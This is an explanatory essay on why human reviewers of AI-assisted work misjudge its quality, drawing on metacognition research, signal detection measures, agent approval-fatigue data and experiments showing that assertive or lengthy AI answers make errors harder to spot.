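# Why human overseers misjudge the quality of AI-assisted work they review

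## What reviewers of AI work judge, and how their errors are measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor an AI system, check what it produces, and correct or override it when necessary. Much of this work is review. The system produces an answer, a block of code, a draft letter or a proposed action, and a person, the reviewer, decides whether it is good enough to accept, reward or act on. Regulators and companies rely a good deal on reviewers. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight, and the makers of chatbots tell users to check important information, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026).

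Reviewers make mistakes, though, and often feel sure of a wrong verdict. Two bodies of research help to explain why. Psychologists and education researchers have long studied metacognition, people's ability to judge their own knowledge and performance, mostly by asking students and laboratory volunteers how confident they are and then testing them. More recently, experimenters have given people AI output with known errors and counted how many they catch. Both kinds of study need careful measures, because a reviewer can do well on one measure and badly on another.

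### Who reviews AI work

Some reviewers are paid raters, whose verdicts developers use to train and test models. The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which moves a model towards outputs that people rate highly. In the standard procedure, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, a language model generates candidate outputs and raters pick the better of two. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each output a score r, and the fitting assumes that

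P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores correspond to a 50% chance that the rater picks A, and a one-point lead for A corresponds to a 73% chance. Developers then adjust the language model towards outputs with high scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the raters' choices a proxy signal, because nobody can write down precisely what people want from a model. The scores therefore include raters' mistakes. If raters regularly prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets the higher score. Experimenters have tested whether training on human approval makes errors harder to spot.

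People who use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files or sending email) instead approve or refuse actions, often one at a time, such as deleting a folder or making a payment. Mitchell and colleagues stress that such a user must get the task done and guard against harm at the same time, while the agent generates material faster than anyone can read it. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked users for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files. People who are asked in this way tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

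Other reviewers are professionals who sign off AI-assisted work, such as a lawyer who files a brief or a doctor who approves a clinical note. They usually know the subject and are accountable for the result, and their review can be very valuable. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, because the clinician has to notice what is missing.

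### Quality, verdict and confidence

Any review involves the true quality of the work, the reviewer's verdict on it, and the reviewer's confidence, meaning how likely they think the verdict is to be correct. A reviewer makes an error when the verdict doesn't match the true quality. Measuring errors therefore requires determining the quality independently of the reviewer, which is harder than it sounds.

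*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) shows how much measured error can depend on which labels are treated as correct. In the study, 51 participants labelled medical images with AI suggestions, and the researchers counted "over-reliance", cases where a participant agreed with the AI and the AI was wrong. This happened in 15.6% of trials over the full set of images. When the researchers dropped 23 ambiguous images and kept 27 clear ones, the figure fell to 11.4%, though the participants' answers hadn't changed. Correcting the labels on five of the remaining images moved 101 trials out of the over-reliance category and 51 into it. Specialists can at least hope to agree on how to label an image, but long texts and computer code, as Mitchell and colleagues note, often have no single correct answer to check against.

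It is also hard to tell whether someone who approved an agent's action made a mistake. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group that set its own permission rules in advance, 148 overreaching actions went ahead, 133 of them with a participant's personal approval. The study counts each of these as a failure of protection, which is reasonable because the actions fell outside the assigned task. But some participants may have noticed the extra action and been content with it, and an approval alone doesn't distinguish them from those who missed the problem.

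A verdict also doesn't show how confident the reviewer is, so researchers have to ask. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving rather than from growing trust.

### A hundred outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 AI outputs, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The reviewer accepts 76 of the right ones and 14 of the wrong ones, with an average confidence of 90%.

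| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Output is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The verdict is correct for 76 + 6 = 82 outputs, so the reviewer's accuracy is 82%, only slightly better than the 80% that a person would score by accepting everything unread. The false-acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts as right, matters more here. It is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The 90 accepted outputs therefore include 14 errors, an error rate of about 16%, compared with 20% without any review.

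Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reviewer catches errors, because it averages over all the outputs, and most of them are right. The distortion grows as AI systems improve. If a better system gets 95 outputs in 100 right, and the same reviewer still accepts 95% of right outputs and 70% of wrong ones, the reviewer's accuracy rises ten points, to about 92%, with no change in the ability to catch errors. Accepting every output would now give a higher accuracy, 95%.

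A more careful reviewer can even be less accurate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task. Signal detection theory separately measures how well a person can tell bad items from good ones and how much evidence the person requires before rejecting an item. The usual measure of ability is d′ = z(share of wrong outputs rejected) − z(share of right outputs rejected), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For the reviewer above, d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.05), or about 1.12. Suppose a second reviewer has the same ability but a lower threshold for rejecting, and so sends back 16 of the 80 right outputs instead of 4. On the theory's usual assumptions, this reviewer catches about 12 of the 20 wrong outputs, twice as many as the first reviewer, but accuracy drops to 76%.

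Which reviewer is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If an accepted error does ten times the damage of a needless rejection, the lenient reviewer's mistakes do 144 units of damage and the strict reviewer's about 96. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the lenient reviewer is better. Accuracy counts the two mistakes equally, which hardly anyone would accept when an error could mean a deleted database or a missed tumour.

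Reviewers can also be measured by the share of right outputs they wrongly reject, which in the example is 4 out of 80, or 5%. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), writing about lawyers who use AI, recommends measuring both how often the reviewer accepts correct output and how often the reviewer catches incorrect output. Published figures can use different denominators. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* reports over-reliance as a share of all trials. By that count, the 14 wrong outputs accepted in the example give a rate of 14%, because they are divided by all 100 outputs, while the false-acceptance rate is 70%, because it divides them by the 20 wrong ones.

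Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't measure how often users wrongly approve a dangerous command, because most of the prompts are probably for safe commands that deserve approval. So the company commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session was changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6% and a false-acceptance rate of 86.4%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

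The figure warrants some caution. Anthropic published it to support handing these approvals to its own automated check, and the testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment. They did know they were being evaluated, though, which may have made them more careful. The test also didn't measure wrongful refusals, so a tester who refused every prompt would have scored perfectly despite being useless as a reviewer.

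Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, apply the same logic to paid raters. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and checking facts, and they report the raters' accuracy separately for questions an AI model got right and questions it got wrong. Without AI help, groups of three raters answered 62.5% of all questions correctly, close to the model's 65.3%. On the questions the model got wrong, the raters were right only 36.7% of the time. Their accuracy on these questions indicates how much a human check could add. By splitting the results this way, the researchers found that raters corrected fewer of the model's errors when they had AI help.

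### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms, both familiar from aviation and monitoring work: people overlook problems the system fails to flag, and they act on its incorrect advice. Automation bias would produce a high false-acceptance rate, but a high rate does not prove automation bias, because reviewers also accept errors when they lack the knowledge to see them or have run out of time. To show that the machine's influence caused the failure, an experiment has to compare how people judge the same material with and without the machine's suggestion.

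Reviewers also err by rejecting good work. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, describes algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm and prefer their own judgement even after seeing evidence that the algorithm performs better. The review suggests that automation bias is often the more dangerous error, which seems right where a mistake is serious or irreversible. But making reviewers suspicious of everything would lower the false-acceptance rate without improving their judgement, and the problem would show up only in how often they reject correct outputs.

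### Measuring confidence

The reviewer in the example was 90% confident on average and right 82% of the time, and so was overconfident by eight points. This is a matter of calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, give the standard test: of all the judgements that a person holds with 75% confidence, 75% should be correct. (Some writers on automation, *From Process to Evidence* among them, use the word for the match between a person's confidence in a tool and what the tool can do. Here it always concerns confidence in one's own verdicts.)

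Discrimination is how well a reviewer's confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, regardless of how confident the reviewer is on average. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which Steyvers and Peters explain as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

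The Brier score combines the two. It is the average, over all verdicts, of the squared difference between the stated probability that a verdict is correct and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was not. Lower is better. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for a correct verdict and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for a wrong one, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply.

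Three reviewers could each give the same verdicts as in the example, 82 correct and 18 wrong, and differ only in the confidence they report.

| Stated confidence | Average confidence | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every verdict | 90% | 0.50 | 0.154 |
| 82% on every verdict | 82% | 0.50 | 0.148 |
| 95% on 60 verdicts (57 correct), 62.5% on 40 verdicts (25 correct) | 82% | 0.76 | 0.122 |

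The reviewer who says 82% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 18 verdicts are wrong. A supervisor with time to recheck 40 verdicts could only pick them at random, and would expect to find about 7 of the 18 mistakes. With the reviewer in the bottom row, the supervisor would recheck the 40 doubtful verdicts and find 15 mistakes. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) also points out that when an AI model has zero discrimination, its confidence scores carry no information about which answers to trust.

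*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) breaks the Brier score down into O + C − R. O reflects how variable the outcomes are, C is the calibration error, and R, resolution, is higher the better a person's confidence separates correct verdicts from incorrect ones. In the table, O is 0.82 × 0.18, or 0.148, in every row. Overconfidence adds 0.006 in the top row, and resolution subtracts 0.025 in the bottom row. In this example, knowing which verdicts to doubt improves the score about four times as much as getting average confidence right.

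People can also be poorly calibrated but good at discriminating between their right and wrong answers. Fleming and Lau imagine a person who answers 60% of questions correctly and reports 90% confidence in every correct answer and 80% in every wrong one. She is badly overconfident, and her Brier score is 0.262, worse than the 0.24 she would get by saying 60% every time. But her discrimination is perfect, so anyone who learned her habits could treat "80%" as a warning and catch every mistake. Relabelling the scale can fix poor calibration when discrimination is good, but it can't help a reviewer who feels equally sure about everything.

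How researchers ask about confidence limits what they can measure. Raters in the study by Shi and colleagues rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "completely confident". These ratings can show discrimination, but researchers can assess calibration only after mapping each point to a probability. A single rating of one's overall ability, such as "I catch most errors", is even less informative. Fleming and Lau point out that it cannot separate general overconfidence from an inability to tell good judgements from bad. They also caution that discrimination tends to rise as a task gets easier, so a reviewer who seems to know when to doubt their judgement of simple outputs may be much less able to do so with hard ones.

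Confidence judgements also differ in timing. A reviewer's confidence normally concerns a verdict already given, whereas much of the education research measures predictions, such as how well a student expects to remember a word pair or a passage next week. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review of 83 studies of confidence, says that the two kinds of judgement draw on different mental resources and that researchers should not use them interchangeably.

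## How people infer what they know from how easy it feels

After reading an AI's answer, a reviewer usually has some sense of whether it is right. Most psychologists who study metacognition think this sense is an inference based partly on how easy the material was to take in, though it may feel to the reviewer like direct knowledge. Much of their evidence comes from students predicting their own memory, and only some of it applies to people checking someone else's work.

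### Predicting one's own memory

*Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study* (Koriat, 1997) describes a version of the standard experiment. Participants study a list of word pairs, one pair at a time. After each pair they make a judgement of learning, an estimate of how likely they are to recall the second word later when they see only the first. The experimenter then tests them on every pair and compares the estimates with the results. The comparison shows the calibration of the estimates and their discrimination, which here means whether participants recalled more of the pairs they had rated highly.

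People are moderately good at judging what they have learned. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, cite a meta-analysis in which the correlation between immediate judgements of learning and later performance was 0.42, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.75 when people waited before judging.

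The simplest explanation for this success is that people directly sense how strong a memory is. On this view, studying a pair leaves a trace in memory, and the learner turns the strength of that trace into a numerical prediction. The prediction tends to be accurate because the same trace later determines whether the learner recalls the word.

Koriat proposed that people predict what they will remember from cues, rather than by sensing the strength of a memory directly. Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as whether the two words in a pair are related. Extrinsic cues are conditions of study, such as how many times the pair appeared. Mnemonic cues are the learner's own experiences, such as how easy a word was to read or how quickly an answer came to mind. People can reason deliberately from the first two kinds, but Koriat thinks they use mnemonic cues mostly without noticing.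 If he is right, predictions are accurate only when the cues match what determines later recall.

His own four experiments fit this account. Repeating a pair or showing it for longer improved recall more than it raised predictions, so participants gave too little weight to the conditions of study. He also describes an experiment by Carroll, Nelson and Kirwan, whose participants studied related pairs until they had recalled them correctly twice and unrelated pairs until they had recalled them correctly eight times. Participants predicted that they would remember the related pairs better, but they later remembered the unrelated pairs better. If they could read the strength of their memories, they should have noticed the effect of the extra practice.

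Even if people could read the strength of a memory directly and perfectly, they would sometimes predict their recall poorly because, as Koriat acknowledges, recall also depends on things other than the memory's strength at the time of the prediction. A more serious problem for the direct-reading theory would be a set of questions on which people were reliably more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

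### When more confident answers are less often right

Koriat found the first sign of this in experiments in the 1970s, which he describes in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008). Participants saw pairs of opposites from foreign languages, some of which they had never heard of, and guessed which word had which meaning, such as "beautiful" or "ugly". They were right 58.1% of the time, somewhat better than chance. Their accuracy rose from 54% for answers they called wild guesses to 66% for those they felt surest about, although they can hardly have remembered words they had never seen. Koriat then ran the task with many items on which most people choose the wrong translation, and on those items participants were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right.

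The 2008 experiment tested the same idea with general knowledge. Forty-one psychology students answered 105 questions, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence from 50% to 100%. Koriat deliberately included misleading questions. A clear majority chose the right answer on 35 questions and the wrong answer on 13.

He measured discrimination with the gamma correlation, which takes each person's answers and compares every right one with every wrong one:

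γ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Gamma compares C, the number of comparisons in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with D, the number in which the wrong answer does. It averaged 0.47 on the questions that most people got right, so the right answer had the higher confidence in about 74% of the comparisons that weren't tied. On the misleading questions gamma was −0.24, and the right answer had the higher confidence in only 38% of them. A supervisor who trusted the students' more confident answers on these questions would have done worse than one who picked answers at random. The students were also badly calibrated on the misleading questions. Their confidence averaged 69.2%, but only 22.9% of their answers were correct.

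Speed seems to have been one of the cues. Students were more confident in answers they chose quickly, whether or not the question was misleading. Quick answers were more often right on ordinary questions but more often wrong on misleading ones. This reversal appeared in both the more and the less knowledgeable half of the group. These are correlations, but Koriat also cites an experiment in which Kelley and Lindsay showed people answers in advance, and the participants then recalled those answers faster and felt more confident in them.

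Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out of Focus*, reports the same pattern across 16 experiments in several domains. Confidence and accuracy rose together on items that more than half of people got right, and moved in opposite directions on items that more than half got wrong. Gigerenzer and colleagues, among others, had argued that overconfidence comes largely from trick questions, and shrinks or disappears when experimenters draw questions at random from a familiar domain. Koriat agrees that people's habits of judgement suit the world they normally live in. But he thinks random sampling also makes people seem better than they are at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, because most of the questions they meet are ones they tend to get right.

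This could matter a good deal for review, because Shi and colleagues' raters were usually wrong on the questions that the AI model had got wrong. Koriat's rule concerns choices between two answers, and he didn't test it on AI output, so it doesn't establish that these raters were more confident when they were wrong. But it would be unwise to rely on confidence to reveal errors that most reviewers miss. Adding a second reviewer and following whichever of the two is more confident may not help either. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One and When They Can Be Worse*, Koriat (2015) found that following the more confident person gave better results than the better of the two people alone when the majority answer was right, but worse results when it was wrong.

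### Large print, visible answers and smooth lectures

To show that ease itself can mislead, researchers need to change how easy something feels without changing how well people learn it. *Memory Predictions Are Influenced by Perceptual Information* (Rhodes and Castel, 2008) did this with font size. Twenty students saw words for five seconds each, half in 18-point type and half in 48-point, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were of recalling each one. They then listed US states for about five minutes as a distraction, and wrote down all the words they could remember. They had expected to remember the large words better, but recalled both kinds about equally well.

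Further experiments tried to get rid of the effect. Font size made no reliable difference to recall in any of the experiments below.

| What participants did | Average rating, small words | Average rating, large words |
|---|---|---|
| Studied one list of single words | 48.6 | 60.8 |
| Studied two lists, with a recall test after each | 36.3 | 42.7 |
| Studied word pairs, half of them related | 48.6 | 52.0 |
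| Studied one list after a warning to ignore size | 44.4 | 48.0 |

Even after taking a test, the students still favoured large words on the second list. Size mattered less when there was a better cue. When some pairs were related and others weren't, ratings depended mostly on whether the pair was related, and large print added only about 3.5 points. An explicit warning also reduced the effect without removing it. Of the 54 students who received the warning, only 17 said afterwards that size had influenced them, yet those who denied any influence still rated large words about three points higher. The difference disappeared only when Rhodes and Castel printed words in alternating capitals, as in "PiAnO", which made both sizes awkward to read. They concluded that large print raises predictions because it is easier to read.

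Other researchers have had mixed success repeating the result. *The Effect of Font Size on Children's Memory and Metamemory* reports a small effect in schoolchildren, who gave words in large type an average rating of 3.78 and words in small type 3.56. But in *Do Judgments of Learning Impair Recall When Uninformative Cues Are Salient?*, 40 participants rated word pairs in large and regular type almost identically, at 38.6 and 37.5. There is some evidence that the effect disappears with long sentences, which are closer to what reviewers read. Blake and Castel (2018) report that a delay between reading and judging also removes it. The font-size effect shows clearly that ease can change confidence without changing memory, but it probably has little influence on anyone reading a report.

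Seeing the answer can distort people's judgement of what they know. Students who study a question and its answer together must predict how they will do without the answer. Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, compare this with an experiment by Newton, who asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song and estimate how often listeners would recognise it. The tappers, who could presumably hear the tune in their heads, guessed about 50%, but listeners recognised the song less than 3% of the time.

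Koriat and Bjork's experiments used word pairs that look more closely related than they are. According to published norms, 72% of people who hear "kittens" think of "cats", but only 2% of those who hear "cats" think of "kittens". The two words look equally well matched whichever comes first, so a learner who sees both may not notice that one order is much harder to recall. Twenty students studied pairs in both orders, along with some unrelated pairs. They predicted 78.1% recall for pairs in the easy order and achieved 78.8%, but for pairs in the hard order they predicted 75.7% and achieved 60.3%. They were also overconfident about the unrelated pairs, predicting 37.3% and achieving 24.3%.

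Koriat and Bjork stress that seeing an answer doesn't by itself make people overconfident, which fits the near-perfect predictions for the easy order. The overconfidence comes from answers that look obvious once they are on the screen but would not have come to mind unprompted. Another of their experiments, with 16 Hebrew speakers, found the same overconfidence for pairs such as "clean–soap", whose words seem to belong together although the first rarely suggests the second. The samples are small, but the results agree with each other. In a follow-up, *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied by manipulations*, Koriat and Bjork reduced the bias by giving learners experience of the test or delaying their predictions.

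Ease can also distort people's view of a whole lesson. Fraundorf and colleagues describe research by Carpenter and colleagues in which students thought they had learned more from a lecturer who stood upright and made eye contact, although the lecturer's manner made no difference to how much they learned. Conversely, people tend to underrate methods that feel difficult. They often learn to tell categories apart, such as different diseases, better by studying mixed examples than by studying one category at a time, but they tend to prefer the second method and think it works better. They also tend to feel that they know material less well after testing themselves on it than after rereading it, even though testing does more for long-term memory.

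### A feeling or a belief?

Rhodes and Castel assumed that words in large print feel easier to read, and that people take this feeling as a sign that they will remember the words. But people might instead hold a general belief that large print is memorable, and apply it when asked to predict what they will remember. The distinction matters because people can correct a mistaken belief once they learn it's wrong, whereas a feeling may keep influencing them even after they have been warned about it.

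In *How Much Do Metamemory Beliefs Contribute to the Font-Size Effect*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2015) had one group study words while a second group watched and predicted the first group's recall. Observers don't share the learner's experience of studying, so their predictions should depend more on beliefs. Hu and colleagues concluded that beliefs contribute to the font-size effect.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual Fluency Affects Judgments of Learning Non-analytically and Analytically Through Beliefs*, tried to separate the effects of ease and beliefs in four experiments. They first measured ease by how quickly people recognised words. Each word flashed on a screen, alternating with a pattern that hid it, and stayed visible slightly longer each time until the participant recognised it. People recognised large words in 1.43 seconds and small ones in 1.75. They also rated the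 large words 13 points higher for later recall, but differences in recognition time accounted for only 6% of that gap. In a later experiment, people rated each word straight after recognising it, and recognition time accounted for 18% of the gap. Most of the effect must therefore come from beliefs, or from aspects of ease that recognition time doesn't capture.

The researchers then tried to change what people believed. They told one group that easily read words are remembered better, and another that they are remembered worse. Among those who accepted what they were told, the first group rated large words at 57.2 and small ones at 46.6, while the second rated them almost equally, at 55.6 and 56.2. These beliefs clearly affected the ratings, but if nothing else had, the second group should have rated small words distinctly higher than large ones. Wang and colleagues suspected that large words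 also got higher ratings because they felt easier to read, though they recognised that other beliefs, such as that large words are more important, could have had the same effect.

So Wang and colleagues told another 71 people that neither ease nor size affects memory. Only 37 said afterwards that they believed this, and even they rated large words higher, at 47.8 against 43.6. Wang and colleagues take this as proof that ease also influences ratings without any belief about it. That conclusion seems a little strong, because people can say they accept a claim and still half-believe the opposite. But the result fits well with the students who ignored Rhodes and Castel's warning, and a mixture of feeling and belief is the most plausible explanation of the evidence so far.

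People may also learn from experience how much to rely on ease. Esser, Lustig and Haider (2022), in *High fluency can improve recognition sensitivity based on learned metacognitive expectations*, trained volunteers to follow a repeating sequence of key presses, sometimes with a steady rhythm and sometimes with an irregular one. The 26 people in the analysis were later better at telling the old sequence from new ones when the rhythm was steady, and it didn't make them more inclined to call a sequence old. This is one small study of a rather artificial task, but it suggests that ease need not mislead people who have learned to expect it to vary.

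### How a feeling of rightness ends thought

Confidence affects what people do next as well as what they report. Richardson and Ball (2024) use a well-known puzzle as an example in *Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework*. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many intelligent people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. A few seconds of arithmetic would expose the mistake, so the question is why people don't check.

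One explanation is that an answer comes to mind with a "feeling of rightness", and people think further only when this feeling is weak. To test this, Thompson and colleagues devised a method in which participants answer each problem twice. They first give the answer that comes to mind and rate how likely it is to be right. Then they see the problem again and take as long as they like to answer.

In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) asked 40 students to judge whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed from their premises. The students gave a first answer, rated how right it felt from 1 to 7, and could then rethink it. The more right an answer felt, the less time they spent rethinking it (an average correlation of −0.44). Answers they later changed had an average initial rating of 3.86,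 compared with 5.35 for answers they kept. Answers they had begun to give quickly also felt more right, but this relationship was much weaker (−0.17).

On half the trials, the researchers slowed the computer mouse so that giving the first answer took about three seconds longer. The delay made almost no difference to how right the answer felt. The feeling apparently depends on how easily an answer comes to mind, not on how long it takes to give.

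But rethinking barely improved the students' accuracy, which rose from 62.7% to 63.1% on trials with a normal mouse. Someone who overrides a feeling of rightness and looks again may still miss the error, particularly without new information or a better method. Stewart and colleagues also found that the students spent less time rethinking and changed fewer answers in the second half of the session, while their feelings of rightness rose slightly. Anthropic's testers likewise blocked fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but it's unclear from those figures whether they felt more confident, grew tired or wanted to finish.

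### From learners to reviewers

Students in memory experiments predict what they will later remember. This is a different skill from judging someone else's work, and a person who is bad at it may still be very good at spotting false statements. Findings about learners therefore apply directly to review only where the same process would also affect a judgement of correctness.

Some experiments did ask about correctness. Rhodes and Castel cite a study by Reber and Schwarz in which people were more likely to accept statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" as true when the text was in an easily readable colour. The participants were judging a fact about the world, as a reviewer does. Koriat's general-knowledge experiments are also relevant because students gave an answer and then rated their confidence that it was correct. Both used short items and gave people no sources to check, so the effects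 may well be weaker for a reviewer with documents to consult.

The problem of the visible answer applies to reviewers too, because they normally read the AI's answer before working out their own. The closest evidence comes from a study by Kelley and Jacoby that Koriat and Bjork describe. People who had solved an anagram themselves could predict fairly well how hard others would find it, but their predictions were much less accurate when they could see the solution. They found it hard to set aside an answer they had seen, and a reviewer who tries to imagine what they would have concluded without the AI has much the same difficulty. But the anagram and word-pair studies showed people correct answers, so they can't measure how often seeing a wrong answer leads people to accept it.

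Research on feelings of rightness is also relevant to reviewers, because they have to decide when to stop checking. Even if an AI wrote the text, the first impression that it "looks fine" is the reviewer's own, and a strong impression could end the search, as it did for Stewart and colleagues' students. This is an inference from people who were assessing their own answers. Richardson and Ball distinguish monitoring one's own performance from monitoring someone else's, and note that researchers developed the theory for individuals and have rarely studied it in professional teams.

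The results on font size, lecturers and study methods are only analogies for reviewing AI-assisted work. They concern how much people think they have learned or will remember, and a reviewer can misjudge both without accepting a wrong output. Carpenter and colleagues' students, for instance, rated their own learning, not whether the lecturer's claims were true. It is reasonable to suspect that a polished AI explanation makes a reviewer feel well informed and so less inclined to check it, but the lecture research doesn't establish that. Neither does research on the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overrate how well they can explain how something works. Even research on professionals often concerns self-assessment. Fraundorf and colleagues report that doctors' ratings of their own abilities predict their measured performance only weakly to moderately. That is a reason for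 caution about self-rated skill in review, but it doesn't measure how well doctors judge anyone else's work.

Reviewers can often run the code, open the cited case or redo the calculation, while the students in these experiments had little to go on except how the material struck them. When Rhodes and Castel gave students a better cue than font size, the students relied on it heavily, and reviewers would probably rely on a test result in the same way. But reviewers have to decide to run the test, and they may be least inclined to do so when the answer feels right.

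## How wording, length and speed make wrong answers convincing

Reviewers who find an answer convincing have little reason to open the source or run the code. How convincing it seems depends partly on features that don't necessarily reflect its accuracy, such as how sure it sounds, how long it is and how many references it has. Experiments that varied some of these features and recorded what people then believed provide fairly good evidence on tone and length, less on references, and mixed evidence on speed. People can also judge text too harshly when they think a machine wrote it.

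### Assertive tone

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early experiment on tone. The researchers had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They told the models to respond authoritatively and persuasively to some requests, and to sound cautious and unsure in response to others. They asked crowdworkers, who couldn't see these instructions, to mark errors in the outputs and check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked 300 outputs themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

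| Hidden instruction | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive text, where the researchers found the most. If the researchers' rates hold for all the outputs, then among outputs that contained factual errors, the crowdworkers accepted at least 91% of the assertive ones and at least 43% of the cautious ones. These are minimums because some of the outputs the crowdworkers marked as wrong may have been right.

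The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three outputs, because the researchers checked only about 60 of each kind. They also acknowledge that their own ratings weren't strictly unbiased. Besides changing the tone, the instructions tended to make cautious outputs shorter, with fewer factual claims, which may have made any errors easier to find.

### Stated certainty and length

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports a later experiment that controlled the wording more tightly. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with an AI model's answers and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. These estimates show both calibration (how closely people's confidence matches the answers' accuracy) and discrimination (how well people tell correct answers from wrong ones). The questions came from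 hard multiple-choice exams and a trivia quiz. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were likely to get wrong, and the three models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, answered only 50% to 63% correctly.

Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance).

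Other participants saw altered responses that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". These responses contained a bare statement of about nine words, a short explanation (typically 24 to 34 words) or a long one (64 to 115 words). Participants' confidence rose with each step up in stated certainty and in length. But longer explanations made them no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. Short explanations already gave a reason, so the extra confidence in long ones can't come merely from having a reason.

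Most of these people knew too little about the exam questions to test an explanation themselves. When they had to choose an answer, they picked the AI's 82% of the time. A reviewer who knows the subject may well rely less on length.

*Eclipsing Expertise* (Essaied, Mellouli and Khoury, 2026) describes an experiment that could help to settle whether eloquence makes errors harder for professionals to detect. Experts see the same AI analysis, with a logical error planted in it, in more eloquent or less eloquent language. The abstract gives the design and "expected contributions" but no results, so the study isn't yet evidence either way.

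### Uncertainty wording as a remedy

If readers respond to "I am not sure", developers could have a model use the phrase when its answer is likely to be wrong. A language model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which users don't normally see. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the participants did.

To estimate what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probabilities, the researchers reused the trials with altered responses, keeping only those in which the phrase happened to suit the probability. They didn't show matched responses to new participants. The table gives the AUC in each case.

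| Model | Model's internal probability | People reading ordinary explanations | People reading matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Calibration also improved. For GPT-3.5, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 26 points to 15. These results look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still an improvement.

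Matched wording improved participants' judgements of the AI, but it didn't make their own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate, apparently because they could tell that an answer was doubtful without knowing the correct one. Across all the multiple-choice trials, participants who rejected the AI's answer were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

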